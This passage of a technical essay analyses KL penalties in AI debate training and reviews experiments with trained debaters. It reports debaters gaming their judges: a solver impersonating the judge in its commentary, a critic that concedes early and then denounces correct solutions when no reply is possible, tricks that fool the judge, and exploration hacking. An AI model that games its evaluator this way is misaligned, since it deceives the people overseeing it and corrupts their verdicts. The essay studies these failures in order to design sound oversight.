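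This is a weaker condition than Nash equilibrium, because the players' choices may be correlated. Suppose two people play rock-paper-scissors by rolling a shared die and both making the move it shows. They always tie, and neither could do better by switching to a fixed move, because the other player uses each move a third of the time. Their joint play isn't a Nash equilibrium, but each player's average, one third on each move, is an equilibrium strategy.

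That property holds in every zero-sum game, and it survives separable penalties. Suppose A's average regret and B's are both at most ε over a long one-shot training run, with strategies a_t and b_t in round t. Then for any fixed a and b,

average of [u(a, b_t) - c_A(a)] ≤ average of [u(a_t, b_t) - c_A(a_t)] + ε

average of [1 - u(a_t, b) - c_B(b)] ≤ average of [1 - u(a_t, b_t) - c_B(b_t)] + ε

When we add these, the verdicts u(a_t, b_t) cancel. Let ā and b̄ be the two average strategies. KL divergence is convex, so the penalty on an average strategy is at most the average of the penalties. This gives

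Z_A(a, b̄) - Z_A(ā, b) ≤ 2ε

so neither debater can gain more than 2ε by abandoning its average strategy, and the averages are close to the penalized equilibrium. In a multi-turn debate, A's penalty also depends on b_t, and the last step fails.

### Adding noise to the best response

Regret is also the basis of the one attempt to design a learning algorithm specifically for debate. In the talk *AI Safety by Debate via Regret Minimization*, Hazan (2023) described debate as a game with perhaps 2^1000 strategies, too many for any method that has to consider each one. An AI system might still find a good reply to everything its opponent has done so far. But even a perfect best-response finder isn't enough in general, because the work needed by any algorithm that uses it still grows with the size of the game.

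Adding randomness avoids this. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Playing Large Games with Oracles and AI Debate*, suppose the system adds a random number to each option's total payoff before picking the best. Regret over T rounds then grows as √(T ln N), where N is the number of strategies. With 2^1000 strategies, ln N is 693, so average regret falls to about 0.1 after 70,000 rounds, up to a constant factor. Their own algorithm also controls a stricter kind of regret, which matters in general-sum games.

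Gumbel noise gives the logit rule again, but with a coefficient that effectively shrinks over time, because the payoff totals grow from round to round while the noise doesn't.

Their experiment with language models is only loosely related to this theory. Two copies of GPT-3.5 Turbo debated 100 reading-comprehension questions, and a third copy, which could not see the passage, judged the debates. The experiment involved no training. They added noise to the judge's probabilities before showing them to the debaters, sampled the debaters' words at random instead of taking the most likely ones, or did both. With both, the judge chose the correct answer more often than without noise (one-tailed p = 0.045), but this is weak evidence because they tried three kinds of noise. Hazan said in the talk that the algorithm itself was "not yet practical".

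### Shrinking the coefficient

Lowering τ during training is the obvious way to return to the base game. As τ falls, the penalized equilibrium approaches the base-game equilibrium nearest to the references, as shown earlier. Cen and colleagues prove that the number of steps needed to get exploitability below ε grows roughly as 1/ε, even if the base game has several equilibria. They suggest lowering τ in stages.

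Training is slowest and least stable when the coefficient is small. Perolat and colleagues trained neural networks on Leduc poker, a small two-round card game, and lowered the coefficient exponentially from 1 to various targets. The best target was 0.05, which gave an exploitability of 0.10, slightly better than the 0.12 of an established method. With lower targets, training sometimes diverged.

### Moving the reference

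A trainer can move the reference policy instead of weakening the penalty. The trainer solves the penalized game, makes the solution the new reference, and repeats with the same τ.

To see why this works in a one-shot game, let a_k and b_k be the solution in round k, with a_(k-1) and b_(k-1) as references, and let a* and b* be any equilibrium of the base game. By the best-response formula,

ln[a_k(y)/a_(k-1)(y)] = q_k(y)/τ - ln Z

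Average this over replies drawn from a*, then over replies drawn from a_k, and subtract. The ln Z disappears, leaving

KL(a* ‖ a_(k-1)) - KL(a* ‖ a_k) - KL(a_k ‖ a_(k-1)) = [u(a*, b_k) - u(a_k, b_k)]/τ

For B, the right-hand side is [u(a_k, b_k) - u(a_k, b*)]/τ. The right-hand sides for A and B add up to [u(a*, b_k) - u(a_k, b*)]/τ, which can't be negative because a* and b* are min-max strategies. So in every round, the total divergence from the equilibrium falls by at least as much as the debaters moved, whatever the value of τ.

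In biased matching pennies with a weight of 1, starting from a fair coin, the rounds go like this:

| Round | First player chooses heads | Second player chooses heads | Divergence from equilibrium | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 68% | 90% | 0.092 | 0.45 |
| 2 | 83% | 91% | 0.025 | 0.16 |
| 3 | 88% | 87% | 0.008 | 0.42 |
| 4 | 87% | 84% | 0.002 | 0.33 |
| 5 | 85% | 83% | 0.001 | 0.17 |

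The divergence falls every time, as it must. Exploitability rises in round 3 before falling again, so a trainer who stopped at the first rise would stop too early.

Perolat and colleagues extend the argument to games with turns, using the reward that divides by the opponent's probability. They prove that the process reaches an equilibrium if every equilibrium uses all options with positive probability, and conjecture that it also reaches one when some equilibrium gives an option zero probability. In Leduc poker, changing the reference every 75,000 steps let them use very large weights.

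Preference learning has since adopted the idea. COMAL applies it to language models, and *Magnetic Preference Optimization* (2024) does the same with magnetic mirror descent. *Your Self-Play Algorithm is Secretly an Adversarial Imitator* (2026) derives the same inequality for a popular training method that uses the previous round's model as the reference. Liu, Oikonomou and colleagues used COMAL to train a 1.5-billion-parameter model for up to 42 rounds, and it won more than half of its comparisons with each alternative. Their convergence proof assumes that some equilibrium gives a nonzero probability to every reply the starting model could give. These replies include gibberish, so the assumption is hard to believe. Even without it, the divergence never rises.

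Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Unregularized Linear Convergence in Zero-Sum Game from Preference Feedback*, drop the penalty. They use a method related to extragradient that predicts the opponent's next move from its last one, and prove that it converges quickly after an initial phase. But their result also requires an equilibrium that gives every reply positive probability, and the initial phase can be extremely long if some replies are rare there.

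### Losing the anchor

A fixed reference limits how far a debater can go in exploiting the judge, but updating the reference each round moves that limit. Each round multiplies a reply's probability by another factor of exp(q/τ), so if the payoff differences between replies stay the same, k rounds at τ have the same effect as one round at τ/k.

Take the earlier example in which the starting model misleads 80% of the time, argues honestly 20% of the time, and uses a trick that fools the judge one time in a million. At a fixed τ of 0.2, the trick stays negligible. If the trainer updates the reference after each round, the debaters' replies are:

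| Round | Misleading | Honest | Trick |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 71% | 29% | under 0.1% |
| 2 | 60% | 40% | under 0.1% |
| 4 | 35% | 64% | 1% |
| 5 | 23% | 70% | 8% |
| 6 | 10% | 50% | 40% |
| 7 | 2% | 14% | 84% |

A trainer who logged only the divergence from the current reference might not notice the problem, because that divergence is at most 0.43 nats in every round. By round 7, however, the debaters are 11.4 nats from the original model. The trainer could detect the problem either by comparing the debaters with that model or by checking a sample of verdicts by hand.

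Evidence from preference learning also supports keeping a fixed anchor. *Provably Efficient Regularized Online RLHF with Generalized Bilinear Preferences* (Lee, Hong and colleagues, 2026) lists reward hacking, loss of diversity and hallucinated text as common results of maximizing a preference score without regularization. Benchmark scores fell when *Iterative Nash Policy Optimization* (2024) removed the KL term towards the original model from its training method.

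Tiapkin and colleagues keep the penalty towards the original model and add a second one towards a slowly updated average of the model's recent versions. The two penalties are equivalent to a single, stronger penalty towards a blend of the original model and the average, which steadies each training step. As the average catches up with the model, the second penalty vanishes, and training settles at the equilibrium for the original penalty alone.

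With a 4-billion-parameter Gemma model, this method won 56% of comparisons against the same self-play without the second anchor, as judged by a larger model not used in training. For debate, it is a way to stabilize training without moving towards a base game in which the best strategy may be to fool the judge.

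## What have experiments with trained debaters shown?

In the largest experiment so far, debate training gave more accurate answers than training against a judge alone, but only after the trainers limited how much the critic could write. Zero-sum rewards have not been enough to keep critics honest. No published debate experiment seems to have varied the strength of a KL penalty, so the predictions about that penalty are still untested.

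### Accuracy with and without a critic

In August 2026, Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported training a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style mathematics problems. The smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite acted as judge and stayed fixed. One network played both solver and critic.

Each side's reward was its share of the judge's votes, subject to the penalty for excess words and the -1 for bad format described earlier.

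| Training | Peak accuracy on held-out problems |
|---|---|
| Judge's verdict, no critic | 72.6% |
| Debate | 74.7% |
| Ground-truth rewards | 77.3% |

Debate therefore recovered about 45% of the gap between the other two methods. The figure is rough because it comes from three runs without a critic, four debate runs and one run with ground-truth rewards. Kenton and colleagues estimate a 99.9% probability that debate had the higher peak, but warn that this is overconfident because the calculation treats several attempts at the same problem as independent.

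After the peak, the solver trained without a critic kept earning more reward while its accuracy fell. It had learned to add commentary that impersonated the judge, and by 30% of the way through training about 90% of its solutions contained such text. Over the same training, the judge's written evaluations shrank from 3,000 words to 500. With a critic, accuracy levelled off near its peak. This stability matters more than the two points, because on questions without known answers a trainer can't see when accuracy starts to fall, so a method that holds its peak is much easier to use.

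The benefit of further turns depended on the judge. With the normal judge, a rebuttal from the solver added nothing. Kenton and colleagues then weakened the judge by turning off its hidden reasoning and limiting its replies to fewer than fifty words. With this judge, verdicts stayed most reliable in debates with a rebuttal, less reliable with only a critique, and least reliable with no critic.

### What the word limit did

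In preliminary runs without a word limit, the critic won on almost all prompts, and Kenton and colleagues report that the solver's accuracy collapsed during training. They attribute the critic's advantage to moving second, which lets it tailor its attack to a solution the solver has already committed to.

With limits of 50, 100 and 150 words, the training curves and peak accuracies were similar. At 150 words the critic used more bold type and emphatic language and occasionally dominated the debate, but the solver's accuracy did not drop. The game must therefore break down somewhere between 150 words and no limit, but the experiments don't show where.

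A critic that keeps to the limit and the format receives no penalty, so the successful runs mostly tested a zero-sum game with a restricted set of critiques. They provide little evidence about games in which the debaters still incur penalties at equilibrium, as they would with a KL penalty.

Wells and colleagues, whose emotive critic was described at the start, ran a similar experiment with a looser length limit. They trained Qwen3-30B-A3B on the harder problems in a standard mathematics dataset, with Llama 3.1 8B as the judge. Each message could run to 768 tokens (roughly 500 to 600 words), and they describe no penalty for length. The rewards were zero-sum.

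The accuracy of the proposed solutions rose throughout training. But after the first 50 steps of the four-turn version, the judge's verdicts became much worse, mainly because it rejected more and more correct solutions. The critic had learned to agree with the solution in its first message and denounce it in its last, when the solver could no longer reply. With a stronger judge, the same Qwen model, the verdicts followed the same trend more slowly. Each setting was run with one random seed.

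The way the training signal was computed probably explains why solutions improved while the verdicts got worse. Wells and colleagues ran eight debates on each question and subtracted the solver's average reward from each of its eight rewards. If the critic's tirades lower every solution's chance of acceptance by the same amount, the subtraction removes the effect, and better solutions still get above-average rewards. This would stop working if the judge started rejecting every solution, because all eight rewards would then be equal.

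Kenton and colleagues suspect that the results also differed because Wells and colleagues' model could already solve most of its problems before training, so it had less to gain from better mathematics. The two experiments differ in models, data, judge and limits, and nobody has rerun either with only the word limit changed.

The critic's behaviour doesn't seem to come from a lack of ability. In a further test, Kenton and colleagues trained only the critic, using known answers and solutions from a fixed model. The critic learned to classify solutions as right or wrong when rewarded for doing so, but improved only slowly when rewarded for getting the judge to reach the correct verdict. A critic that knows whether a solution is right may therefore still get little reward from this judge for saying so.

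### Was there a KL penalty at all?

Kenton and colleagues call their learning algorithm proprietary and mention no KL penalty. If there was one, it was probably weak. One prompt told the critic to confirm correct solutions, and the critic often conceded early in training but rarely did by the end. Another prompt told the solver to give wrong answers, and training still brought its accuracy back to about the usual peak. A strong penalty for moving away from a reference model with the same prompt would have kept wrong answers common.

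Wells and colleagues describe a plain policy-gradient method and don't mention a KL penalty either. They trained with Thinking Machines' Tinker service, whose documentation lists a default KL coefficient of 0 and a suggested range of 0.01 to 0.1. Unless they changed the default, their debaters had no KL penalty.

Whether a penalty in that range would have stopped the harsh critiques depends on how often the starting model writes them. Suppose it writes them 1% of the time and Tinker's coefficient works like τ. By the gain-to-rarity rule, the harsh style would take over if it raised the critic's payoff by about 0.05 with a coefficient of 0.01, or by about 0.46 with a coefficient of 0.1. In the earlier example with a trick, honest arguments were the most common kind only when τ was between 0.033 and 0.072, so the suggested range includes some values that are too low and some that are too high.

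Debate trainers may be taking their regularization defaults from a setting that differs from theirs. Lambert notes in *Lecture 10* that best practices for regularization differ between RLHF and training on verifiable rewards, such as checked answers. Debate resembles RLHF in that its reward comes from a judge that can be fooled.

A penalty can also do harm when the starting model is bad. Brown, Kirch and colleagues started from very bad models to study exploration hacking, in which a model avoids trying the behaviour that training is meant to reinforce. In their first experiment, a critic judged the claims of a fixed liar. They had trained the critic to accept false claims about health, and it caught only 8% of them. They then rewarded it for correct verdicts, except that a judge of strength c punished it for accepting a health lie only with probability c.

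Catching the lie always had a higher average reward, by c, so weak judges should only have slowed the recovery, and they did slow it. Even with c = 1, the critic caught about 74% of the lies by the end of training and was still improving, while a critic without the bad habit reached about 90%.

Brown and colleagues don't mention a KL penalty. Adding one towards the damaged critic would change its final catch rate as well as the speed of training. By the best-response formula, the final odds of catching a lie would be (0.08/0.92) × exp(c/τ). At τ = 0.05 and c = 0.5, the critic would still learn to catch nearly all lies. At c = 0.1, it would catch only 39%, however long the training lasted.

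Their second experiment used full self-play debates with zero-sum rewards. The starting model had learned to answer every multiple-choice question wrongly and was instructed to keep doing so on health topics. Accuracy recovered much more slowly on health than on the other topics, and longer debates lengthened the delay.

Collusion was an early explanation, but Brown and colleagues ruled it out because the debaters agreed with each other less on health questions than on others. The instruction seems to have stopped improvements on other topics from carrying over to health, which made up only about 14% of the training questions. When health questions made up half of each batch, both groups recovered at the same rate. The theory in earlier sections treats each position in a debate separately, but as this result illustrates, what a network learns in one position depends on how often it trains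 on similar ones.

### Two experiments with a KL penalty

Guan and Hou (2026) used an explicit KL penalty in *When Debate Fails*. They tested prover-estimator debate on reading comprehension. In this variant, a prover breaks a claim into smaller claims, and an estimator gives each one a probability of being true. The prover chooses which smaller claim to break down next, and at the end a stronger language model, the oracle, checks the last one. The prover and the estimator both started from a Llama model with 1 billion parameters.

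The prover trained with GRPO and a KL penalty towards the starting model. Its divergence from that model stayed almost flat, and its average reward was mostly negative. Versions with 3 and 8 billion parameters did little better, with rewards near zero.

Guan and Hou don't give the coefficient, so an overly strong penalty may be the cause. If the starting model used two ways of breaking down a claim equally often and one earned 0.1 more reward, a prover at τ = 0.05 would move 0.33 nats from that model. At τ = 1 it would move only 0.001 nats, which would look flat on an ordinary plot.

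A weak learning signal is the more likely cause, though. The estimator trained directly on the oracle's labels, with no KL penalty, and it also failed to improve steadily, with accuracy staying around 60%. The oracle's labels were noisy, and the prover's smaller claims often had little to do with the original claim. The main runs lasted up to 100 iterations and updated the prover only in every fifth, so at most 20 times. Rerunning the experiment with the KL coefficient at zero would test this explanation. If the prover still didn't change, the penalty wasn't the cause.

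Guan and Hou's result is too weak to support their conclusion that the theory's incentives don't translate into equilibria that training can reach. Their prover hardly changed during training, so the experiment can't show what behavior the incentives would have produced. The game also wasn't zero-sum, because the estimator's score depended on its calibration and the prover's on the oracle's feedback.

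In an older experiment, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024, *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*) had two copies of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model argue for assigned answers about a short story that the judge couldn't read. They trained the model with a version of direct preference optimization (DPO). The KL penalty in this method is easy to overlook because DPO trains on pairs of replies instead of adding a penalty to a reward.

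For two speeches y and y', let r be the judge's expected confidence in the speaker's side after each. The training target for the preference between them is

σ(γ [r(y) - r(y')])

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. The model's own preference is

σ(β [ln(π(y)/ρ(y)) - ln(π(y')/ρ(y'))])

Training pushes the second towards the first. If they match for every pair, then

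ln(π(y)/ρ(y)) - ln(π(y')/ρ(y')) = (γ/β) [r(y) - r(y')]

This is the best-response formula again, with τ = β/γ. Arnesen and colleagues set β to 0.5 and γ to 7, so the implied coefficient is 0.071. A speech that raises the judge's confidence by 0.1 should become about four times as likely relative to the alternatives. (The match isn't exact, because the data are finite and a small extra term favours the better speech of each pair.)

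With this penalty, the debaters' estimated win rate against an average version of the model still rose from 31% to 67%. The judge's accuracy rose by 4 percentage points, although nobody had trained the debaters to improve it. The debaters also quoted 96% more words from the story than at the start.

Arnesen and colleagues compared trained debaters with "consultants", models trained to persuade the judge without an opponent. The consultants quoted less as training went on, and the judge became no more accurate. Their success also carried over less well to a second judge. But the consultants had a weaker penalty than the debaters, because they trained with γ = 10, which implies a τ of 0.05. Some of the contrast might come from that rather than from the missing opponent. Training both at the same ratio of β to γ would be an easy way to check.

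In preliminary work by NYU's Alignment Research Group, each side gave a single speech, and the opponent's role was already unclear. Judges did better with more skilled debaters, but the same improvement appeared in comparisons without debate training. In the later experiment, judges were as accurate after one round of speeches as after two, so the debaters' replies to each other seem to have added little.

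### Best-of-N selection as a KL budget

Researchers can study debate with less compute by sampling N replies from an unchanged model and keeping the one that does best with the judge. This also keeps the debater near its reference model, and the distance between them is easy to calculate.

Rank every possible reply by its score, and let x be the share of the reference model's replies that score lower. For a single sample, x is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. For the best of N samples, its density is N x^(N-1). The divergence is the average logarithm of this density under the selected replies:

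KL = ln N + (N - 1) × (average of ln x) = ln N - (N - 1)/N

since the average of ln x is -1/N. If some replies have equal scores, the divergence is lower. The last column below gives the τ at which a KL penalty would allow the same divergence, supposing that the replies' chances of winning are spread evenly between 0 and 1:

| N | KL divergence in nats | Comparable τ |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.4 | 0.09 |
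| 20 | 2.0 | 0.05 |
| 50 | 2.9 | 0.02 |
| 64 | 3.2 | 0.015 |

The research group Arcadia Alignment used this method in 2026 to imitate debate training with Claude Sonnet 4.6. For each question, the researchers sampled 50 solutions and 50 critiques of each solution, and a weaker model judged each pair. This let them calculate how often the chosen solution would be right if the solver picked the best of up to 20 solutions and the critic picked the best of up to 10 critiques. The main tests covered 28 programming problems, grid puzzles and formal proofs.

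The calculation works backwards from the critic's choice. The solver's payoff for a solution is its average score against the selected critiques, with no credit for how far the critic has moved from its usual behaviour. The setup is therefore a small version of the own-penalty form, with a separate budget at each turn.

On the programming problems, selecting solutions by the judge's score alone raised the win rate and lowered accuracy. Adding an ordinary critic fixed this. But using the best of 10 critiques instead of an ordinary one made almost no difference to accuracy on any of the three kinds of task. Taken at face value, this would mean that debate needs a critic, but that the critic doesn't need to be trained.

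The budget is a good reason for doubt, because selecting the best of N can make a reply at most N times as likely as before. In the earlier example, only one critique exposes the flaw, and the reference model writes it 1% of the time. Ten samples include it with probability 1 - 0.99^10, or 9.6%. That isn't enough to deter the solver, which does better with the flawed answer until the critic exposes it 17.6% of the time. A critic trained with the comparable KL penalty, τ = 0.09, would expose it 99% of the time. The two methods allow similar divergence when scores are spread evenly, but training with a KL penalty can make a rare, decisive reply much more likely than best-of-N selection can.

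Sampling can also miss rare behavior. If the model writes a certain kind of critique once in a hundred tries, a pool of 50 critiques has a 61% chance of containing no example of it. At N = 64, a trick that the model uses once in a million replies would appear in fewer than one selected reply in 15,000. Arcadia Alignment acknowledges that selecting separately for each question can't discover a trick that works on every question, but reinforcement learning might.

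Results on individual questions suggest that better critics help when they can find a decisive argument. On five of the ten programming problems, the selected critiques improved accuracy, apparently because more of them included a worked counterexample. On another problem, where even the best of 10 critics couldn't find a counterexample, selection lowered accuracy.

One of the helpful critiques is a little worrying because it persuaded the judge with a wrong number. The program being critiqued used a wrong formula for the average number of steps a random walk needs to visit every point of a network. The judge gave the program a 59% chance of being right after a weak critique, and 0% after a stronger one with a counterexample. The counterexample was three points in a row, with the walk starting in the middle. The formula gives 6 steps. The critic was right that this is wrong, but it said the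 correct answer was 4. The correct answer is 5, because the walk takes one step to reach an end and then four on average to reach the other.

Another possible explanation for the null result, suggested in a comment posted under the results, is that extra critiques help mostly by making the judge's score less noisy. Averaging the judge's scores over several ordinary critiques improved accuracy a lot, while picking the harshest critique added little beyond that, except on programming problems with a rebuttal.

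Experiments with real training suggest the opposite. *RLAC* (Wu, 2026) trained a generator and a critic together on factual writing and code, and found that critics that kept learning were more effective than fixed ones. However, an external checker decided whether the critic's objections were valid, which a debate judge can't do reliably. Kenton and colleagues found in preliminary debates that fixed critics did no better than no critic, and concluded that training the critic alongside the solver is essential. But their fixed critics were models accessed through an outside interface, so they may have differed from trained critics in other ways too.

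The same preliminary trials included debates in which the judge could declare a draw, and these did no better either. Kenton and colleagues don't say whether a draw gave each debater a reward of one half, which keeps the game zero-sum, or penalized both, so the failure can't be attributed to either rule.

### What cross-play can miss

In self-play, both sides may improve at the same pace, so a steady win rate doesn't show that training has settled. Kenton and colleagues therefore used cross-play, in which a debater from one stage of training faces opponents from another. They matched each version against opponents from 5% of the run earlier and 5% later.

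Newer solvers did better against a fixed critic until about 40% of the way through training, and newer critics did better against a fixed solver for about the first 25%. After that, neither side made consistent gains, and there were no clear cycles in the results. This is decent evidence that the debaters weren't cycling through strategies, because in a cycle each side keeps adjusting to what the other has just been doing, so newer versions would keep beating slightly older opponents.

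However, cross-play uses only the opponents that training produced. In the earlier example with a slick argument, a penalty on detailed critiques led the critic to write only general ones. Every version of that critic would lose to the slick argument 60% of the time, so the cross-play results would look stable. A detailed critique would cut the solver's chance of winning to 20%, but no version of the critic would write one.

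### Testing with an unpenalized opponent

The experiments leave the effect of the KL penalty almost untouched:

| Study | Verdict reward | Other limits on the debaters | KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kenton and colleagues | Zero-sum | Charge for excess words, -1 for bad format | None mentioned |
| Wells and colleagues | Zero-sum | 768 tokens per message | None mentioned |
| Brown and colleagues, self-play | Zero-sum | None mentioned | None mentioned |
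| Guan and Hou | Separate rewards for each role | Limited depth | On the prover, coefficient not given |
| Arcadia Alignment | Zero-sum | One to three paragraphs per critique or rebuttal, no hidden reasoning | Implicit, up to 2.0 nats for the solver and 1.4 for the critic |
| Arnesen and colleagues | Judge's confidence in each side | Two speeches each | Implicit, τ = 0.071 |

None of them compares several KL coefficients with everything else held fixed. None compares the own-penalty form with the zero-sum form.

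A direct test would train debaters at several KL coefficients, say 0, 0.01, 0.03, 0.1 and 0.3, with a few random seeds for each. The trainer would then freeze each solver and train a new critic against it, with no KL penalty and only the verdict as reward. A new solver would train against each frozen critic in the same way. The combined gain of the new critic and new solver over the original debaters is a lower bound on exploitability, because the new training might miss the best reply.

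The word limit should stay in place at first. Without it, the new critic would probably win by writing more, as in Kenton and colleagues' preliminary runs, and that would hide the effect of the KL penalty. A second set of runs could then remove the limit.

The results would also show whether the original training had reached its penalized equilibrium. At that equilibrium in the own-penalty form, a debater that switches strategy can raise its reward from the judge by at most τ times the extra divergence. For example, if τ is 0.05 and the new critic moves 4 nats further from the reference than the old one, the limit is 0.2. If the new critic wins 0.3 more of the verdict, the original critic had not reached its best response.

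Experimenters should record each role's divergence from the original model, with separate figures for replies to sound and to flawed solutions. If the zero-sum form encourages solutions that are awkward to criticize, as predicted in earlier sections, switching to it from the own-penalty form at the same τ should raise both the critic's average divergence and the share of flawed solutions.

The questions should have known answers so that any gain for the new critic can be interpreted. If the new critic wins by exposing errors that the old one missed, the penalty had been holding back valid criticism, whereas wins that come from getting correct solutions rejected would show that the penalty had been protecting the judge from misleading criticism.

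Much of the method already exists. Kenton and colleagues have trained a critic against a frozen solver, though they used ground-truth rewards and a solver that hadn't been through debate training. Best-of-64 selection could be a cheap first pass. A large gain would show that the frozen debater is exploitable, but if there is no gain, rarer replies might still beat it. The full test would take 45 training runs (five coefficients, three seeds per coefficient and three runs per seed). Wells and colleagues estimate that a 100-step run costs $250, so the total would be about $11,000.
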